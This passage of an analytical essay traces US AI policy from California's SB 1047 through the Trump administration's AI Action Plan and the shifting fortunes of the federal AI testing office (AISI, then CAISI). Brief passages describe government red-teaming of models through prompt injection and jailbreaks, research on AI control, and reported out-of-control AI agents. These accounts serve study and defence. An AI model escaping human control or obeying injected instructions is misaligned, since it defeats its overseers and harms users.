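Several of the opponents in Congress were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, who had earlier asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill was preoccupied with hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Timnit Gebru had made much the same complaint about effective altruists. Lofgren also wrote that the bill would make companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Supporters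 answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that NIST had issued guidance in July and that the bill did not make it compulsory. Under the final text, developers only had to "consider" it.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. She denied to KQED that she was trying to hold Wiener back as a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged real improvements but still opposed the bill. They made their own capture argument, that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might come to dominate the regulator. Their argument was a forecast about an agency with no record yet, but it was closer to Stigler's theory than the argument over EA donors was.

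### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29.

He gave two main reasons. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering how people used a system, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

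Newsom did not mention effective altruism, and he rejected some of the arguments made by the bill's opponents. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work approvingly. His worry about smaller models also suggested wider regulation, whereas investors had complained that the bill already covered models that were too small. It is unclear from his stated reasons how much the lobbying influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener.

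The outcome counts against the strongest form of the charge that effective altruists had captured AI policy, at least in California. EA-funded advocates got a bill written and passed by both houses, but it did not become law.

### "Little Tech" and the Trump campaign

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*. They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups and that large companies used regulation to keep them out. They said their firm would back politicians of either party who supported start-ups. The name appealed to sympathy for small businesses, though the firm managed more than $35 billion.

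Within two weeks both men had endorsed Trump. They warned that Biden's administrative state threatened to crush Little Tech (Hetzner, 2024). Besides AI, their grievances included the treatment of cryptocurrency companies and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

The Republican platform that month promised to repeal Biden's AI order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed radical ideas on the technology. Republicans would instead support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Andreessen and Horowitz read the passage aloud on their podcast, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan, according to the transcript in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

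The platform's complaint was about left-wing ideology and free speech, and it did not mention EA donors. Republicans thus adopted the investors' main demand before they began blaming those donors.

### Cruz's letter

On November 21, two weeks after the election, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented the letter as exposing a European effort to hamstring American AI.

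The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, lists the centre's activities. The centre's staff had lobbied in Washington, answered federal requests for comment and spoken at a Senate forum. It belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and a NIST draft on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. That week it was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz wrote that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office" in New York.

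This evidence shows a foreign organisation trying to influence American policy, which may be enough to raise a question under the Act. It gives much weaker support to the letter's opening claim that European governments had "moved to regulate within the United States". Cruz did not show that the British government paid for the centre's lobbying or told it what to say. Being cited in a NIST draft is also weak proof of control.

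Ball and Cruz blamed the same centre but attributed nearly opposite motives to it. In his article, Ball had named it among the groups funded by effective altruists and preoccupied with catastrophe. Cruz did not mention effective altruism in his letter. He said the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", and he described AI safety as a concern with disinformation, bias and the environment that would lead to censorship. Those three issues were largely the concerns of effective altruism's critics on the left.

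### Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings

After the election Andreessen explained his endorsement on several podcasts, including Joe Rogan's and Bari Weiss's. He said he and Horowitz had met Biden officials in May 2024 and found the meetings "absolutely horrifying". By his account, the officials told them that AI would be left to two or three large companies under close government control, and that there was no point in funding start-ups. When Andreessen objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, he said they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

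If Andreessen's account is true, it would be the best evidence yet for commercial capture, because the government would have been planning the cartel he warned about in 2023. But TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew who else was in the room or how they remembered the conversation. It added that Andreessen had been warning against AI regulation long before the meetings, and that the administration's public measures were milder than the plan he described.

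Sam Altman has disputed Andreessen's account, according to *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. His company was an obvious candidate to be one of the favoured few, so he had good reason to deny the account whether or not it was true. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI, called the account "True" in 2026 and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. But Sacks had not worked for Biden, and the officials' later jobs are not evidence of what they said in May 2024.

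Horowitz was there, and he had given a milder version on the July podcast, saying that people in the White House thought they knew start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That was a prediction about cost, which many people in the industry shared, whereas Andreessen described a plan. An investor might have mistaken an official's prediction for a plan, or Horowitz might have been holding something back during the campaign.

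The public record supports the milder version. Biden's order required reports, not permits, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open models for the time being. Neither fact rules out a private remark about plans for a second term, but the account of a deliberate plan comes only from two investors who had a large financial interest in the subject.

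### David Sacks goes to the White House

On December 5, 2024, Trump named Sacks his "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar", a post that did not need Senate confirmation. Sacks was a venture capitalist with investments in both industries, a former PayPal executive and a host of the *All-In* podcast. He had held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. Trump said Sacks would make America the leader in both fields and protect free speech online. Later that month Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior policy adviser on AI. Fortune (2025) credits the two men with producing the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025.

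## The reversal of Biden's AI policy, January to July 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By the end of July his administration had set a new goal for federal AI policy, defended it before other governments in Paris and published a plan for carrying it out. The administration did not blame effective altruists or their donors in any of the main documents, although Vice President JD Vance suggested that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect themselves.

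### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

The AI order was item (ggg) on a list of Biden's measures, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions in the West Bank. The list had 78 items, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the list's preamble (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), the White House attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for revoking the AI order in particular.

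The Washington Times (2025) reported that one supporter of the reversal, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, blamed Biden's order on "AI doomers & decels" ("decels" are people who want to slow technology down). Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that also supported the reversal, called the order overreach and welcomed limits on presidential emergency powers. The group had a point about those powers, since Biden had based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act.

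Competition with China soon became the most prominent argument. On inauguration day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it described as "on par" with OpenAI's, and a week later markets fell on reports that it had matched American results at a fraction of the cost, according to Roll Call (2025). DeepSeek's model made it much easier to argue for speed, but it can't explain the revocation, which the Republican platform had promised six months earlier.

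Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on January 23. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It requires officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. It also gives the president's science adviser, AI adviser (David Sacks) and national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan.

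The order also states that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but defines neither phrase. Biden's order had dealt with bias mainly as discrimination by automated systems, whereas Trump was concerned about developers building political slant into models. In *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, an industry newsletter welcomed the lighter regulation but noted that ideological bias was the exception.

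The White House officially justified dropping Biden's order by citing "onerous and unnecessary government control" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with an order that created no licensing requirement. The administration chose more careful wording in its July action plan, which said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a prediction about later rules.

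### What lapsed and what survived

The main casualty was the duty to report to the Commerce Department on the largest models and computing clusters.

Much else outlasted the order, at least for a while. Agencies' existing guidance stayed in place until officials reviewed it, and the AI Safety Institute continued, under a new name from June. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, had to revise Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and replaced them with two new ones. In March, the White House told Congress that a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden's order had amended, remained in effect. A separate Biden order on building AI infrastructure remained in force until July 23, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The AI diffusion rule on chip exports, which Biden's officials had issued a week before leaving, also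 remained in place for the time being.

Companies kept testing their models voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) says that it typically evaluated models before their release and in partnership with the developer, and that it had advised many of the leading companies on their safety frameworks. So the repeal probably changed little about what those companies did that spring, but it mattered more for what the government could find out if one of them stopped testing.

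### Vance in Paris

Vance gave the fullest public defence of the new policy on February 11, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, regulation would stay light, American systems would be free of ideological bias, and AI would create jobs for American workers.

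Vance then said that calls for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. His argument matched Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. It also repeated Andreessen's criticism of "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, but left out the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it. Vance also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers", borrowing the investors' slogan "little tech" from the year before.

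Vance's question is worth asking about any rule, but his claim about who was asking for rules was out of date. OpenAI's Sam Altman had requested a licensing agency in 2023, but most of the largest developers had fought California's SB 1047 in 2024. Altman told Trump at the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre venture, that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you". Vance didn't name any company or rule. His one detailed example of small firms suffering was Europe's privacy law, which has nothing to do with AI catastrophes.

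He did mention nonprofits, but in connection with the culture war. He said that governments, businesses and nonprofits had pushed "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and he recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He also warned of authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda.

Vance acknowledged that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", a line Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Most listeners heard the opposite message. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join more than 60 nations in signing a joint statement. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

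### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Executive Order 14179 had called for. It carried the names of science adviser Michael Kratsios, Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and consists almost entirely of recommendations to agencies.

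The plan did not bring back the reporting duties. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. These deletions mostly affected the concerns of critics like Timnit Gebru and barely touched the subjects that effective altruists cared about most. The plan also told agencies to find and repeal rules that held AI back, and recommended a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. Agencies that fund AI would consider whether a state's AI laws might make the funding less effective.

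The plan's new items included a rule that the government would buy large language models only from developers who ensured that their systems were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed safety institute, would test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The plan also promised to support open-weight models, which anyone can download, to speed up permits for data centres, and to put together packages of American chips and software for export to allies. It proposed tightening export controls to cover components of chip-making equipment that existing rules had missed, and suggested using location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling.

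The plan also adopted a good deal of what AI safety groups had been asking for:

- **Interpretability and control.** The plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommends that the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), on control systems for AI, and on resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety.
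- **Evaluations.** NIST and other science agencies would support research on how to measure AI systems. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
- **Testing of frontier models.** CAISI would lead tests, in partnership with developers, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Agencies would try to recruit leading AI researchers for the work.
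- **Biosecurity.** Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

The plan was at least as strict on synthetic DNA as Biden's order. It also called for helping to protect AI companies from theft and preparing for AI emergencies.

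Safety groups had proposed several of these ideas to the White House in March, when it was collecting comments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asked for ambitious research on reliability and security and for more government capacity to evaluate models. METR asked for formal standards for measuring dangerous capabilities and better security at the leading developers in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025).

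The plan did not include everything METR wanted. METR wanted standards to cover a model's ability to work alone for long periods, automate AI research and subvert human control, and it wanted the government to prepare reporting requirements in case they became necessary. The plan's section on frontier risks covers weapons, cyberattacks and foreign systems. It does not list a model escaping human control as a national security risk, although the DARPA research might help with that problem. The plan therefore left the fear most closely associated with longtermists out of its account of the danger, though it included many of their practical measures.

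This overlap complicates the charge of capture. Critics had treated federal testing of frontier models as evidence that effective altruists had captured Biden's officials. Sacks and his colleagues were not beholden to the movement, yet they also recommended such testing, for reasons of national security. Officials can evidently want these measures without belonging to the network, though the plan does not show where Biden's officials got the idea.

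### Which reason went with which decision

Besides the general argument that regulation is costly, officials made three others between January and July, though not all three for every decision. They argued that the US was competing with China and other rivals, that AI systems had a "woke" bias, and that safety was a cover for incumbents.

| Decision | Competition with rivals | Ideological bias | Protection of incumbents |
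|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation, January 20 | No | Only in a general attack on diversity programmes | No |
| Executive Order 14179, January 23 | Yes, as "global AI dominance" | Yes | No |
| Paris speech, February 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action Plan, July 23 | Yes, throughout | Yes, for purchasing and NIST's framework | Once, to justify the revocation |

The plan's introduction quotes Vance's remark that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and says "that is why" Trump rescinded Biden's policies on day one, but neither of the January orders nor the fact sheet mentioned incumbents. Andreessen had been making the argument since 2023, so Trump may have had it in mind in January, but it seems more likely that officials added it afterwards. They cited no evidence that Biden's order had protected any incumbent.

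The argument about bias had the most specific consequences, because it led to instructions on what NIST should delete and what the government should not buy. Competition with China was the main argument for deregulation, but it was also the argument for more government involvement through export controls and the testing of frontier models, because, according to the plan, the dangers in American models would probably be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

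### How the two sides received the plan

Safety advocates were more pleased with the AI Action Plan than the Paris speech might have led them to expect. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, called the recommendations promising and listed frontier model testing first and interpretability second. Bullock also liked the plan's restraint on state laws, which came soon after the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on them, but he warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the same research programme and called the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk". The free-market American Enterprise Institute complained that the plan did too little. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among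 the gaps, although the White House plan has a section on it.

Anthropic said that many of the AI Action Plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and that it hoped for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls. The White House publicized this approval in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

The same collection, which contains only praise, shows how much venture capitalists liked the plan. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners welcomed "streamlining regulation" and more energy for AI. The policy arm of General Catalyst, another venture firm, said it had submitted views on behalf of start-ups. A lobby for "Little Tech" companies commended Trump, as did Alliance for the Future, which had fought SB 1047. But Amazon and IBM were pleased too, and Meta praised "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours".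 Vance's question about incumbents also applies when they ask for fewer rules.

Trump launched the plan at an event hosted by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, and the Hill & Valley coalition. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) called it a "victory lap" for accelerationists and argued that Andreessen's outlook had almost entirely displaced the ethics and safety camps of the Biden years. This fairly describes who attended, but it understates how much of the safety camp's work the plan included.

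The three executive orders Trump signed at the ceremony support Goldman's reading better. TIME describes them as speeding up permits for infrastructure, promoting exports of American AI and banning federal purchases of ideologically biased systems. None of them dealt with interpretability, frontier testing or DNA screening, which remained recommendations. Goldman expected the safety and ethics camps to regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

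## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A small office at NIST already had agreements to test frontier models when the White House recommended in July 2025 that the government do so. The Biden administration had founded the office as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration had just renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office had hired Paul Christiano despite reported objections from NIST staff, so if effective altruists had captured any federal office, it was most likely this one.

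### An office without powers

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and Britain founded a counterpart around the same time. The US institute's task, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems by developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. It could not license a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

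The AI Safety Institute depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, for joint research on what the models could do, what risks they posed and how to reduce those risks. The institute, together with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements, but neither company had to accept them.

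The office has always been small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, and the article argues for a stronger center, but its numbers are consistent with the Associated Press's, since both imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

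This makes the institute an unlikely target for capture under Stigler's theory. A company that captured it would have gained influence over voluntary guidelines, and perhaps a government endorsement of its safety work, but no barrier against rivals. A donor network that hoped to change how officials thought about AI would have had more reason to want control of it.

### The first months under Trump

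The institute remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February 2025, about a month after NIST's director had left. According to press reports at the time, nobody from the institute joined Vance's delegation to the Paris summit that month.

On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) said the cuts would fall on people still on probation, usually their first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, and Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to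 notice when AI might create nuclear or biological risks.

The institute survived the threatened layoffs. They are weak evidence that anyone in the administration was targeting AI safety in particular, because Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was targeting probationary workers across the government, and the same cuts threatened the NIST staff who distributed subsidies for chip factories. Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed as commerce secretary on the day the layoff threat was reported, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch model" based on standards.

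The clearest sign of a political change came in March, when Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "responsible AI", and asked the scientists to reduce "ideological bias", a phrase close to the one in Trump's January order. Timnit Gebru's side of the field used the term "responsible AI" more than effective altruists did, so officials were dropping the language of two groups that had criticised each other for years.

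Britain's Labour government made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The term "safety" was evidently losing favor even among governments that had no objection to effective altruism.

### Lutnick's reasons and the new mandate

Lutnick announced the US institute's new name on June 3, 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece written the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory"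 but interpreted the announcement as a commitment to keep AI standards while shifting the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so Lutnick's complaint does not describe it well. He may have meant Biden's AI policy in general. He did not mention effective altruists, their donors or fears of catastrophe.

Lutnick gave CAISI six duties. Here they are beside the institute's work as NIST described it in August 2024:

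| | AISI, August 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary agreements, with access before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations |
| Risks | Risks of advanced AI, "across a range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | For safe AI | For secure AI, with help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
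| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Comparing them with American models and checking them for backdoors and malign influence |
| Work abroad | Partnership with Britain's institute | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and securing US dominance of standards |
| Other agencies | Not mentioned | Developing tests with defence, energy, homeland security, White House science and intelligence officials |
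| Power over companies | None | None |

The institute's testing changed mostly in name. CAISI stayed within NIST, kept making voluntary agreements, and kept Christiano, who was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. Commerce had hired him to do national security testing, which is close to the mandate as Lutnick described it. Some had seen his appointment as the best example of EA influence at NIST. Trump's officials could have removed him, but they evidently found him useful.

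The word "demonstrable" could matter more. CAISI can demonstrate that a model would help someone hack a computer by having the model try to hack one. In 2025 it would have been much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape human control, the danger that longtermists worry about most. The mandate allows work on that danger, since "such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" gives officials an easy reason to put it last. That reason has since weakened. By November 2026, the Associated Press story was describing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control AI agents.

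The duties concerning foreign models and foreign regulation were a real change. CAISI was now supposed to represent American interests against other governments' rules while also serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in Washington and evaluating industry's products. This mandate gives more reason to worry about capture by companies than the old one did, because an office that has to defend American developers abroad has some reason not to embarrass them at home. This doesn't prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which would require evidence that the companies had sought these duties and that the duties harmed the public.

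### What CAISI measured

The AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025. It had offices in San Francisco and Washington and was looking for engineers, biologists and security experts. Its projects included:

- attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
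- tests of how much models could help with hacking, chemistry and biology
- the statistics of AI testing, including whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to
- "foreign political bias" in models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also worked on voluntary guidance. In January 2026 it asked the public how developers should measure and improve the security of AI agents, with answers due by March 9 (ANSI, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems*, 2026).

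CAISI's best-known publications were its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd credited CAISI with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid unsafe products (Budd, 2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the office works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on July 8. Its staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but that it was only about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

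In ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, a model is given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, where a model rewrites programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 44% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and kept it private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test.

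The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI also tested the model in a simulated office, hiding hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it.

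There are fairly good reasons not to discount these comparisons, even though CAISI's mandate includes promoting American dominance. The assessment describes its methods in detail and reports results that favour the Chinese model. The American models' capability scores also depended on the companies' help, because CAISI tested non-public versions with some safeguards switched off.

People can support this work without believing in longtermism. Someone worried only about Chinese hackers could want the same measurements as someone worried about human extinction, which may be why the office continued after the administration that created it left.

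### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove him, partly because it disliked Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that also blamed his ties to the company. These accounts are compatible,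 since a director can still be in onboarding on the fourth day.

The Anthropic explanation is plausible, although the department did not give it. Officials already knew where Burns had worked when they chose him, so his career alone can't explain why they changed their minds. He would have been judging the models of two former employers, which was a reasonable objection, but the department did not raise it either. The reported objection was to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting, and the accounts do not describe it as an objection to effective altruism.

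His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On May 5, about two weeks after his selection, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI had not been among the firms that signed up to help the old institute in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen. Developers often handed over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see everything a model could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

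Fortune (2026) presented the agreements as part of a return to oversight that the administration had once rejected. The White House was indeed discussing a larger government role in reviewing models before release, but CAISI's testing was not new. Lutnick had put it in the mandate eleven months earlier, and the 40 evaluations the office had completed very likely took more than two weeks.

Fall resigned on July 20 after about three months. The department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. PYMNTS repeats a report that his position was always meant to be temporary, but the department did not describe it as temporary in April, when a spokesman introduced him as "the next Director". Mitchell (2026) reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director. The department said it could name a permanent director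 within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

### The order to stop publishing

While Fall was still in charge, CAISI became much less public about its work. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the new testing agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the office over national security concerns, and CAISI reportedly received an order to stop publishing its test results. A June 2 executive order had just assigned the classified testing of models' hacking abilities to other agencies.

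Budd objected on June 26. He wrote that open findings help other researchers, that leading American companies trusted CAISI's experts, and that its public comparisons had shown how Chinese models measured up against American ones. Budd, a conservative Republican, was using the administration's own argument about China to defend the successor to Biden's safety institute. He supported the National Security Agency's new role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible".

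The ban was not total at first. CAISI published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) on July 17. That month it also published a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's institute, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both covered Chinese models, so officials may have mainly wanted to keep findings about American ones quiet.

The Action Plan told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate", but CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026). He also asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. There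 is decent evidence that Burns was ousted but little that Fall was, and Khanna himself wrote earlier in the letter that Fall had resigned.

CAISI also had little say in the government's largest decisions about frontier models that summer. It appears to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers, and CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence. Transformer also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI credited the British institute, but not CAISI, with finding several vulnerabilities in their new models. Elsewhere, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's own summary of a government test, so it needs some caution.

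### CAISI under the White House

In the autumn the office received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. This time the office's mandate barely changed. The six duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

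Control of the office changed more than its duties did. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center about six months earlier, which would explain why Budd had addressed his letter to them. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

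By November 8, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, had told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Either could happen, because the center relies on voluntary access and has no law behind it, which leaves it little power to resist the White House.

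In early November, more than three months after Fall left, Raman was still acting director and the center had stopped publishing its research. It still had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, but no company was legally required to submit a model to it or act on its findings.

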